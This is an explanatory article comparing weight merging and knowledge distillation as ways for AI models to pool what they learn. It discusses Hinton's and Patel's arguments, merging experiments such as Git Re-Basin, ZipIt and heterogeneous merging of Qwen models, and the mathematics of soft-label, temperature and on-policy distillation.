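# Knowledge distillation as a cross-architecture alternative to weight merging

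## What does it mean to say that AI systems can pool knowledge?

AI systems pool knowledge when each ends up with what all of them had learned separately. The two most discussed methods are weight merging, which combines trained models by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside them, and distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Merging works reliably only between models descended from a common trained ancestor, but distillation doesn't require one. This difference matters because some arguments about the future of AI, including its dangers, rest on the idea that machines can pool what they learn in ways people cannot. Those arguments depend on which method is used and between which models.

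### Models, bases and the ways of combining them

A neural network is a program built from many simple units connected in layers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training repeatedly changes the weights to improve the network's outputs, so the weights hold what the network has learned. The network's architecture is its design, meaning the kind, number and size of its layers. Two networks can have the same architecture and completely different weights.

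Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. This stage uses the most computing power. A base model is the trained checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from which developers make later versions. They mostly do this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. One base model can have many fine-tuned descendants, and together they form a family. Models without a common base are unrelated, even if their architectures match.

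Copying a model means duplicating its file of weights. The copy has everything the original had learned, but copying alone doesn't pool knowledge. If two copies are then trained on different data, neither gains what the other learned. Merging tries to combine what both learned in a single model. In its simplest form, it averages each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other, so two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ produce a third with weights (θ₁ + θ₂)/2.

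The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". For pooling, the teacher need not be more powerful overall, as long as it has learned something the student has not. The student keeps its own weights and architecture throughout. Only outputs pass between the two models, often as synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written.

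### Hinton's claim about identical copies

The best-known statement of the pooling idea comes from Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, so the model survives the loss of any one of them. An analog learner, such as a brain, relies on the quirks of its own hardware, so its knowledge is lost when that hardware fails. It can pass on some of that knowledge only by having a younger learner mimic its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

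Digital agents have another route. Suppose n copies of a model all start from the same weights θ. Each copy studies a different dataset and works out the change to its weights, Δᵢ, that would absorb what it saw. Every copy then moves to the same new position:

θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

The copies are now identical again. Each has trained on only one dataset but carries some information from all n, and the cycle can repeat. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that one such exchange transfers around a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections.

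Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a June 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said that averaging makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. Both figures look like rough orders of magnitude, not measurements. In the formula, a lesson that only one copy met enters the average at 1/n of its original strength, so a single round of averaging is a poor way to pass on one fact. Averaging is better suited to helping many copies absorb a large body of data together over many rounds.

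Hinton explicitly limits his claim to copies of one model. The agents in his account are "identical", and in the Bristol lecture they are copies of "exactly the same neural network". Some versions of the claim omit this condition. MIT Sloan, for example, quotes him as saying that "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". On its own, this could be read as a claim about AI systems in general, but he was talking about many copies of one model running on different hardware. Hinton already assumes the shared base that averaging requires, so pointing out this requirement doesn't refute him. It is a valid objection to the broader conclusion that all AIs can share what they know this way.

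Using distillation to defend the broader conclusion is awkward, because Hinton describes learning by mimicking outputs as the handicap of analog learners, including people. If unrelated AI systems have to rely on it, they share knowledge roughly as a teacher and pupil do. They may still do it far better than people, but their advantage would then be in speed, cost and detail, and would need to be measured.

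### Patel's version: collective advantages

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea more broadly in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The economics blog Marginal Revolution ran an excerpt that January in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). Patel assumes AIs that can do basically anything a human can, and asks what a company would look like if they did all the work and all the managing. He argues that people who try to picture this think too much about how smart each model will be and miss the advantages of being digital, which "have nothing to do with raw IQ". People can copy, distil, merge, scale and evolve AIs in ways that have no human counterpart.

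Patel illustrates merging with a central AI he calls "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai sees his company through filtered reports and meetings, whereas mega-Sundar would send out thousands or millions of specialised copies of itself, then reabsorb what they had learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel contrasts this with human social learning, in which people spend years or decades teaching newcomers what they need for a job, because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted". He also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of societies as collective brains, whose inventiveness depends on how many minds they contain and how freely ideas move between them. In this view, an AI firm would have an enormous number of minds and pass ideas between them almost perfectly.

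Patel says that a "merge" need not be naive averaging of weights. He mentions three alternatives: written summaries, shared latent representations (the internal numbers a model computes while it works, passed directly to another model) and surgical edits to the weights. Any model, whoever built it, can use a written summary if it reads the language, but a surgical edit has to fit the particular network that receives it. An objection to weight averaging therefore applies to only part of Patel's claim. In a footnote, he even suggests that firms may prefer to keep their AIs communicating in discrete tokens, the units in which language models read and write, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful.

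Patel labels the essay "Shooting-the-shit" and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of human-level AIs will work. That 25% covers the whole picture, from copied managers to evolving companies, not pooling in particular. Still, anyone who cites the essay as a forecast is claiming more than Patel did.

### Why pooling matters to arguments about AI risk

Pooling knowledge could let AIs outperform people even if no AI is smarter than the best people. Many people doubt that a machine could be vastly more intelligent than any human, and some dismiss worries about AI for that reason, but the argument from pooling doesn't depend on settling that question.

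If a thousand researchers each spend a month on a different problem, each ends up knowing one problem well and can learn some of the rest by reading and listening. If a thousand AI systems that reason no better and learn no faster than those researchers pool what they learn perfectly, each has a thousand months of experience after the same month. Perfect pooling is an idealisation, but systems that achieved even a modest fraction of it would pull ahead of the researchers over a few years.

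Hinton also connects pooling to danger, but by a different argument. According to the University of Toronto, he was alarmed by rapid progress in language models and by the scaling advantages that digital intelligences get from copying and sharing information. In his abstract, he reasons from efficient sharing that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people, and he warns that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. Hinton thus treats pooling as a reason to expect superintelligence, while Patel treats it as an advantage that would matter even without superior individual intelligence. Patel, however, is writing about firms and markets, not catastrophe. The risk argument in the last paragraph combines Hinton's concern with Patel's mechanism.

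Copying and pooling support different claims in these arguments. A developer that can run a million copies of a skilled engineer has a million engineers whether or not they share what they learn. The dispute about merging affects only the further claim that whatever one AI system learns becomes available to all the others. If systems can pool knowledge only within a model family, a lesson learned in one family stays there until someone finds another way to transfer it.

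### The dispute, step by step

Put as a sequence, the argument and the reply run as follows.

1. AI systems can pool knowledge by merging their weights.
2. Merging works reliably only between models that share a base.
3. So pooling is confined to models of one family.
4. But distillation carries capabilities between unrelated models.
5. So the need for a shared base is irrelevant to claims about AI knowledge pooling.

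Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, since researchers can merge models, or distil one into another, and test the result. Steps 3 and 5 are inferences. Step 3, that pooling is confined to one family, follows only if merging is the only way to pool, and distillation is offered as another way. Step 5 needs more than the fact that distillation works between unrelated models. The shared-base limit would still restrict pooling considerably if a student recovered only half of what its teacher knew, if distillation cost as much as training from scratch, or if the teacher's owner could refuse access to it. So someone can accept step 4 as stated and still reject step 5, which depends on how much knowledge distillation transfers and at what cost.

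The need for a shared base is an empirical observation about trained networks, so it may have exceptions. Separately trained networks tend to represent the same things in what McCann (2026), working with small language models, calls "mutually unintelligible interior coordinates". Recent work shows that these coordinates have more in common than they appear to.

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's internal representations. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took a different model's internal state for the word "France", rotated and rescaled it with a simple formula, and substituted it for the first model's state for "Germany". The transfer counted as a success if the answer changed to "Paris". Across 20 pairings of 12 base models, from eight product lines such as Llama, Qwen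 and Gemma, the median success rate was 41%. Swapping in the receiving model's own state for "France" worked 55% of the time, and control conditions such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. The best pairing, at 46%, put states from GLM-4-9B into Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer.

That is strong evidence that models trained separately by different companies have structure in common. The experiment didn't merge the models, since no weights changed, and it didn't really pool their knowledge either. It used only facts that both models could already recall, and the receiving model retrieved "Paris" from its own weights after the borrowed state specified the country. Still, the 41% counts against the view that unrelated networks are too different for any direct exchange, and a future method that aligned weights as well as internal states would directly undermine step 2.

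### Four cases

"AI systems" can refer to models that are related in several different ways, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so. Four cases need to be considered separately.

1. Running copies of one model. They share a base by construction, and as long as they keep synchronising they share every weight. This is Hinton's case.
2. Specialists grown from one base. A developer might fine-tune one copy of a model on medicine and another on programming, then want a single model that can do both. The two have a common starting point but have moved away from it in different directions. Patel's specialised copies, reporting back to mega-Sundar, mostly belong here.
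3. A model and its successor with a new architecture. One developer owns both and can do whatever it likes with them, but the layers may differ in number or size, in which case the two sets of weights have no matching positions to average.
4. Models of rival developers. Their bases differ, their architectures may or may not, and neither company will necessarily let the other see its weights or train on its model's outputs.

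The limit to "one family" applies to successive models from the same developer as well as to models from different companies. If a developer pools the experience of a million copies into one model and then trains a replacement from scratch on a new design, it cannot carry that experience over by averaging weights. Keeping the old architecture wouldn't help by itself, because a fresh pre-training run produces a new base. Unless some other method transfers the knowledge, each new generation has to learn it again.

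Between rival firms, the obstacle may be as much commercial as technical, and Patel's essay assumes this. Patel writes that General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it wants, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving behind it without stealing intellectual property. He expects this kind of knowledge to become a firm's main protection against competitors once labour is trivial to copy. The near-perfect sharing he describes happens within a single firm, so even if he is right, the AIs of competing firms might not pool their knowledge.

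## Why does merging weights require a common base model?

Merging combines weights position by position, so it helps only if the weights in matching positions do the same job. In two models fine-tuned from one base they mostly do, because both models started from the same weights. Two models trained separately lack this correspondence, even if one developer trained both on the same data with the same architecture.

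### Averaging and task arithmetic

A common refinement of plain averaging, called task arithmetic, works with each model's changes from the base. If θ₀ stands for the base's weights and θᵢ for those of a model fine-tuned from it on task i, the task vector is the difference between them:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The developer sets each λ to control how much its task counts. If every λ is 1/n, the result is the plain average, the same formula that Hinton's synchronised copies follow. With a larger value, such as λ = 1, what only one model learned is added at full strength instead of 1/n, but task vectors that change the same weights may then interfere with each other.

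Crisostomi (2026) shows in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient step, the change training would make to the weights to reduce errors on that task. Adding several task vectors is therefore roughly like taking one training step on all the tasks at once. This suggests that the base model matters because a gradient describes how errors change near one particular set of weights, here θ₀, and there is no reason to expect the same step to help a model with very different weights.

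### Two perfect networks with a useless average

A tiny network is enough to show how averaging fails. Its units apply a function called relu, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Two such units can compute the absolute value of x, written |x|. One responds when x is positive, the other responds when x is negative, and the output adds them together. Suppose two developers each train such a network, and the units end up in opposite orders:

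Network A: relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

Network B: relu(−x) + relu(x) = |x|

Network A computes relu(x) + relu(−x) and network B computes relu(−x) + relu(x), so they give the same output for every input. But each unit's input weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so both weights average to 0 and the merged network outputs 0 for every x. Swapping B's two units before averaging would have made the merged network give the same output as A and B.

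Uneven mixes do less damage than even ones. If each merged input weight is α times B's weight plus (1 − α) times A's, the merged network outputs |1 − 2α| · |x|. At α = 0.02 the output is 4% too small, and at α = 0.5 it is zero.

Swapping units in the same layer doesn't change a network's outputs, provided each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the total for a network is the product of these numbers across its layers. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The arrangement a training run ends up with depends on its random starting weights, so two separate runs will almost never produce the same one.

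### Linear mode connectivity

To test whether two models can merge, researchers measure the loss at points along the straight line between their weights, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1. The loss is a number that is higher when the model's outputs are worse. If it stays about as low along the whole line as at the two ends, the models have linear mode connectivity. The height of any rise between the ends is called the loss barrier. In the |x| example, the loss peaks at α = 1/2, which is the plain average of the two sets of weights.

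For large language models, a shared pre-trained starting point is the most important cause of linear mode connectivity, according to a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. One reason is distance. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two descendants of one base stay close together. The survey gives a bound on how much averaging can hurt, in which the average's loss exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most

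(C/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here C measures how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter. The bound is a guarantee for models that are close together, but it doesn't prove that distant models fail.

The other reason is that models fine-tuned from the same base keep their units in the same order. Pre-training determines what each unit responds to, and fine-tuning mostly preserves this. Unit 7 in one model therefore still corresponds to unit 7 in another, so there is no need to match up the units before merging.

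A shared base does not guarantee that merging will work. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which even fine-tuned models lacked linear mode connectivity. Long or aggressive fine-tuning should make this more likely, because it moves the weights further from the base and gives the units more opportunity to change their roles.

### Aligning the units first

If order were the only obstacle, reordering one model's units before averaging would remove the need for a common base. *Git Re-Basin* tested this idea on image classifiers. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then reordered the units of one to match the other. Their fastest method uses only the weights. It reorders one layer at a time to make it as similar as possible to its counterpart, and cycles through the layers until nothing improves. Finding the best order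 for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, but this method took seconds to minutes.

Alignment eliminated the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It also did so for ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only when the layers were much wider than standard. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, alignment removed 67% of the barrier.

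One of their experiments came closer to pooling what separate networks had learned, by merging two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. Each saw 80% of the images for half of the classes and 20% for the other half. On the combined test set, the merged network had a lower loss than either of them but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

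In *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) merged networks that had learned entirely different classes. A network that recognises birds may have units with no counterpart in one that recognises dogs, so matching units one to one forces dissimilar units together. ZipIt also allows a unit to merge with a similar unit in its own network. The table gives accuracy on all the classes together when each network had learned half of them. The CIFAR-10 networks were widened ResNet-20s and the ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s.

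| Method | CIFAR-10 (5 + 5 classes) | ImageNet (200 + 200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.0% | 0.3% |
| Git Re-Basin | 46.2% | 3.1% |
| ZipIt, all layers merged | 79.1% | 8.6% |
| Both networks run side by side | 87.4% | 63.3% |

ZipIt did well on the easy problem but badly on the hard one, ImageNet, where random guessing scores 0.25%. Stoica and colleagues raised the ImageNet score to 60.9% by merging only the first 10 of 50 layers and keeping the rest separate. But that version was barely merged and needed 90% of the computation of running both networks.

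In November 2026, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai described a different use of reordering in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. They look for an order in which the two networks don't interfere with each other, rather than one that pairs up units that do the same job. In the |x| example, each network might have four units but need only two. If A uses the first two and B the last two, adding their weights together leaves both networks intact inside the merged one, which outputs 2|x|. Rescaling then reduces the output to |x|.

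Earlier in 2026, Ito had found that very wide networks come close to this without reordering. Simple networks needed 8,192 units per hidden layer, and VGG-11, an image classifier, needed 16 times its normal width. Reordering reduces the width required. With it, Ito and colleagues merged a network that recognises digits with one that recognises items of clothing, and the result behaved approximately like the two run side by side. Enough spare width can therefore substitute for a common base. However, these are small image classifiers, and a language model trained hard enough to use most of its capacity may not have much width to spare.

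### Merging language models of different shapes

All the alignment methods above assume that the two models have the same architecture. Researchers tried two ways around this requirement in 2026.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, match units by how they behave. Their method transfers weights from a source model, usually a large one, into a smaller target model that keeps its own shape:

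1. Run both models on the same sample of text and record how strongly each unit responds.
2. Give every pairing of a source unit with a target unit a cost, equal to 1 minus the correlation between their responses.
3. Find the cheapest overall matching by optimal transport, a technique originally meant for problems like shipping goods from many warehouses to many shops. One unit can be matched in part to several others, so the layers don't have to be the same size.
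4. Match whole layers in the same way, using the total costs from step 3.
5. Use these matchings to translate the source's weights into the target's layout, and blend a small share of them into the target's most active units (128 per weight matrix by default).

For the selected units in a given target layer, the new weights are

W_new = W_target + α · (Σₘ Pₘ Qₘ W_source,ₘ Rₘᵀ − W_target)

The sum runs over the source's layers. Pₘ measures how closely source layer m corresponds to this target layer, Qₘ and Rₘ are the unit matchings on the layer's output and input sides, and α is the share taken from the source. Cui and colleagues got the best results with α between about 0.05 and 0.15. They also trained the merged model further on a small set of examples, with the transplanted part frozen. The scores below are percentages, and the Malay row is the unweighted mean of five subject categories.

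| Test | Original target | Merged | Merged, then trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Cantonese | 25.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Thai | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| Finance | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Medicine | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 |

Merging alone usually raised scores, by up to four points, but it is less clear that the gains come from knowledge in the source model. When the researchers varied the size of the source on the Malay test, with further training each time, the mean score was 45.9 with a source of 1 billion weights, 46.5 with 8 billion and 46.9 with 32 billion. A model with 8 billion weights should have far more knowledge to transfer than one with 1 billion, yet it added only 0.6 points. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from elsewhere, probably the further training.

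Most of these pairs also come from one model family, with weights transferred from a Llama 3 source to a small Llama target. The exceptions are the finance test and a robustness check on Malay and Indonesian, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the source. The target improved there too, by a few points on a few tests. This is the best evidence so far that transferring weights between models from different developers can be useful. Cui and colleagues also report that their method, with further training, beats distillation, but they give the results as normalised scores, which show the ranking and not the size of the difference.

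In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (July 2026), Fan, Hou and colleagues tried a much simpler method that doesn't match units. They expanded the smaller model to the larger one's shape, set the extra weights so that they had no effect, and averaged the two models' weights. The Qwen2.5 models they merged, with 14 and 32 billion weights, scored an average of 0.7044 and 0.7424 over 16 tests, and they report a score of 0.7525 for the merged model.

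That score uses the best of four mixing ratios for each test, so no single model achieved it, and a developer has to release one model. The best single mixture, 98% the larger model and 2% the smaller, scored 0.7481. A pair of Qwen3 models did better, scoring 0.7427 and 0.7474 separately and 0.7610 in their best single mixture, again at 98% to 2%.

The reverse procedure cuts the larger model down to fit the smaller one. The trimmed model is nearly useless by itself. A 32-billion-parameter model trimmed to the shape of a 14-billion-parameter one solved about 1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Yet mixing 1% of a trimmed 32-billion-parameter model into Qwen2.5-3B raised the small model's average score from 0.5459 to 0.5554.

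Part of this effect is unrelated to the larger model's knowledge. With a 2% share, the small model's GSM8K score rose from 0.657 to 0.703, but random noise of similar size raised it to 0.681, about half of the gain. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, noise accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement. Something does seem to transfer, but anyone reporting a small gain from this kind of merging needs to compare it with the gain from noise.

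In the group's September follow-up, *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they mixed between 0.5% and 2.5% of various specialist models into Qwen2.5-3B. With a specialist in ranking search results, the better of their two methods raised the average ranking score from 13.75 to 15.17, and noise raised it to 14.52. A programming specialist raised the average on coding tests from 58.6% to 60.2%, while noise lowered it.

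Every model in both papers is a Qwen model or was built on one, and Fan and colleagues suggest that related Qwen models keep compatible low-level structure. The results therefore apply to one developer's models of different sizes and generations, and provide little evidence about rivals' models. Giving the smaller model a 2% share also does little to pool knowledge, because anything found only in that model enters the mixture at a fiftieth of its strength.

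### Architecture or training history?

The expansion step in the July paper makes it possible to separate two obstacles that usually come together. Before expansion, the 14-billion model scored 0.878 on GSM8K. After Fan and colleagues had put it into the 32-billion model's shape, it scored 0.880, so the change of architecture cost nothing. They then mixed it with the real 32-billion model in different proportions:

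| Share of the 32-billion model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.880 |
| 10% | 0.806 |
| 20% | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 70% | 0.450 |
| 80% | 0.860 |
| 90% | 0.905 |
| 100% | 0.901 |

After expansion, both models had the same architecture and each could solve nearly nine problems in ten, but an equal mixture of their weights solved about one in a hundred. Since their shapes now matched, the remaining explanation was their different training histories. The two models had learned similar skills but stored them in different places, as the two |x| networks did on a much smaller scale.

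Averaging two models' weights requires matching positions, which depend on architecture, and weights that play the same role in those positions, which depends on training history. Expansion and optimal transport can get around differences in architecture with fairly little compute, but nobody has found a dependable way around differences in training history for large models. Experiments on small networks also suggest that training history is the main obstacle. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect, and concluded that linear mode connectivity comes from how networks are trained and not from their architecture. Architecture still has some influence, since wider networks were easier to merge in their experiments and in those of Ito and colleagues.

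Common ancestry therefore matters more for merging than identical architecture, although merging is usually said to fail "across architectures". A developer that wants a larger model without losing the ability to merge could expand the old base and continue training it, instead of pre-training a new model from scratch. Because the larger model would descend from the old base, the old specialists' task vectors could be expanded in the same way and added to it. This should work at first, for the same reasons that ordinary fine-tuned models merge, but less well as further training moves the new model away from where it started.

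## How does distillation carry a capability from one model to an unrelated one?

Distillation avoids the problem of matching positions because it never combines the teacher's weights with the student's. Training adjusts the student's own weights until its outputs are close to the teacher's on the same inputs. Unit 7 in the student doesn't have to compute the same thing as unit 7 in the teacher, and the two models can have different numbers of units and layers.

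Averaging the weights of networks A and B, which computed |x| with their units in opposite orders, produced a useless network. But a third network trained on A's outputs (3 for an input of 3, 2 for an input of −2) can learn |x| with its units in either order, or with twenty units instead of two. B would work equally well as the teacher, since its outputs are the same as A's.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators and named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They thought people had neglected it because they identified a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model could change form and keep its knowledge. They suggested treating knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn if it has enough capacity. Hinton's later remark that learning by imitation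 is slow and painful is about the speed of the transfer, not whether it is possible.

However, the student learns only from the inputs someone chooses. If the training data included only A's outputs for positive numbers, a network that returned x would fit them perfectly but be wrong for every negative number. Distillation also runs in one direction, so two models need a transfer each way to combine their capabilities. Alternatively, several teachers can train one student, which the developer then copies.

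### Training on the teacher's text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats. A teacher model can therefore provide the text it writes, the probabilities it computes at each step, or both.

Hard-label distillation uses only the text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) introduced a version for machine translation, and the usual procedure now is:

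1. Collect prompts, such as maths problems or coding tasks.
2. Have the teacher write one or more responses to each.
3. Discard responses that fail a check, where one exists.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining responses, token by token.

If yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, cₜ is the prefix before it and p is the student's probability, the loss is

L_hard = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

A token adds 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training therefore corrects the student most where it gave the teacher's choice a low probability.

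*SimCT* (2026), a study of distillation between model families, illustrates how developers filter synthetic data. The teacher generated eight responses to each maths or programming prompt. The researchers kept one per prompt, using correctness checks where available and other quality filters otherwise, leaving 10,000 examples per teacher.

Filtering lets a student train on better answers than the teacher usually gives. A teacher that solves a problem one time in eight has about a 66% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight independent attempts. The improvement depends on checking the answers, so it is easiest to get in subjects like maths and programming, where a program can do the checking.

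Hard-label distillation works between any two language models that handle the same kind of text. The student's tokenizer splits the teacher's text into the student's own tokens, so the two models can use different tokenizers.

### What the other probabilities convey

Soft-label distillation also uses the probabilities of tokens the teacher didn't choose. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the prefix is "Fever and a stiff neck suggest". The table gives invented probabilities for a teacher and two students.

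| | meningitis | flu | fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Student 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Student 2 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

If the teacher writes "meningitis", the hard-label loss is −log 0.70 = 0.36 for both students, even though one's main alternative is flu and the other's is a fracture. Training on this loss would also push both students' probability of meningitis towards 1, although the teacher's is lower.

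The soft-label loss weights every token by q, the teacher's probability:

L_soft = −Σₜ Σₐ q(a | cₜ) log p(a | cₜ)

For the single position in the example, this is 0.68 for student 1 and 1.37 for student 2, so training would now correct student 2's ranking of the alternatives. The 0.68 comes from the teacher's own uncertainty, and no student can go below it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that the excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

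KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

It is 0 for student 1 and 0.69 for student 2.

Sampled text can convey the same information as soft labels, but it takes many samples. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "flu" about 280 times and "fracture" about 20 times, and the average hard-label loss would approach the soft-label loss. Thinking Machines Lab makes this point about sampled text in general in *On-Policy Distillation*. A soft label replaces many samples from the same prefix, which matters because most long prefixes occur only once in a training set. The equivalence depends on random sampling, so it fails if the teacher always writes its most probable token or if the developer filters the responses.

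### Temperature

A confident teacher assigns tiny probabilities to most alternatives. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that is assigned a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, the numbers might be reversed. The ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles more, but probabilities this small barely affect the training loss.

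Their solution is to divide all the scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities. If zₐ is the score for token a, its softened probability is

exp(zₐ/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T)

At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 become 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the least likely token now has more than four times its original probability. The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to T = 1 afterwards. Softening also shrinks the corrections by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on the correct answers.

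"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one with 800 units per layer made 146 when trained normally. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, recovering 91% of the difference despite having a different architecture and its own weights. The large network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the student gained some of the benefit without seeing any shifted images.

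In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When they raised the student's tendency to answer "3", using the test set to choose the amount, it recognised 996. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

In another experiment, they combined models without a common base. They trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same architecture from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities. Accuracy in classifying short frames of sound rose from 58.9% for a typical network to 61.1% for the averaged output. A single network distilled from the average reached 60.8%, or 86% of the gain. Averaging the networks' weights would be expected to fail, but averaging their outputs works, just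 as the average of A's and B's outputs is still |x|. The ten networks had trained on the same data, though, so they had much less to gain from each other than models trained on different data would.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Training a student on text the teacher wrote is called off-policy distillation. Its weakness is that the student, when used, has to continue its own text, which can differ from the teacher's. If the student makes an arithmetic mistake that the teacher never makes in the second line of a solution, the rest of the solution follows a prefix unlike any in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

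Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which the damage from such errors grows with the square of the text's length. Suppose a student makes one error per 10,000 tokens. A 1,000-token answer then contains an average of 0.1 spoiled tokens if each error spoils only one token, or about 50 if each error spoils everything after it.

On-policy distillation uses text the student has written:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
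2. The teacher processes the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. This takes a single pass, because the teacher writes nothing.
3. For each token, the developer's program compares the two models' probabilities.
4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens the teacher rated higher than the student did, and lowers it for those the teacher rated lower.

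The loss used by Thinking Machines Lab is

L_on = E_{y∼p} Σₜ [log p(yₜ | cₜ) − log q(yₜ | cₜ)]

where E_{y∼p} means the average over responses the student writes. At each position, this estimates KL(p ‖ q), the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models' places in the earlier formula.

In one of the company's examples, a small Qwen3 model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the model treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The student learns from the scores a larger Qwen3 model gives to its tokens. Here, the larger model gave low scores to the tokens where the reasoning began to go wrong, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, since that followed from what came before. A right-or-wrong grade would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not where the mistake occurred.

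*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared the approaches using T5, an older family of language models. Averaged over three student sizes, on-policy training improved the starting student 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the standard methods did, depending on the task. These comparisons used forward KL or something close to it, so the advantage came from training on the student's text and not from reversing the divergence. The two choices are separate, although developers often make them together.

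### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a small student can learn only one of two approximations to the medical teacher.

| | meningitis | flu | fracture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Concentrated student | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

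Forward KL favours the spread-out student because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to something the teacher might write. Reverse KL favours the concentrated student because it penalises writing things the teacher rarely would. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL because a spread-out student, such as one that outputs "fracture" a fifth of the time, produces poor text.

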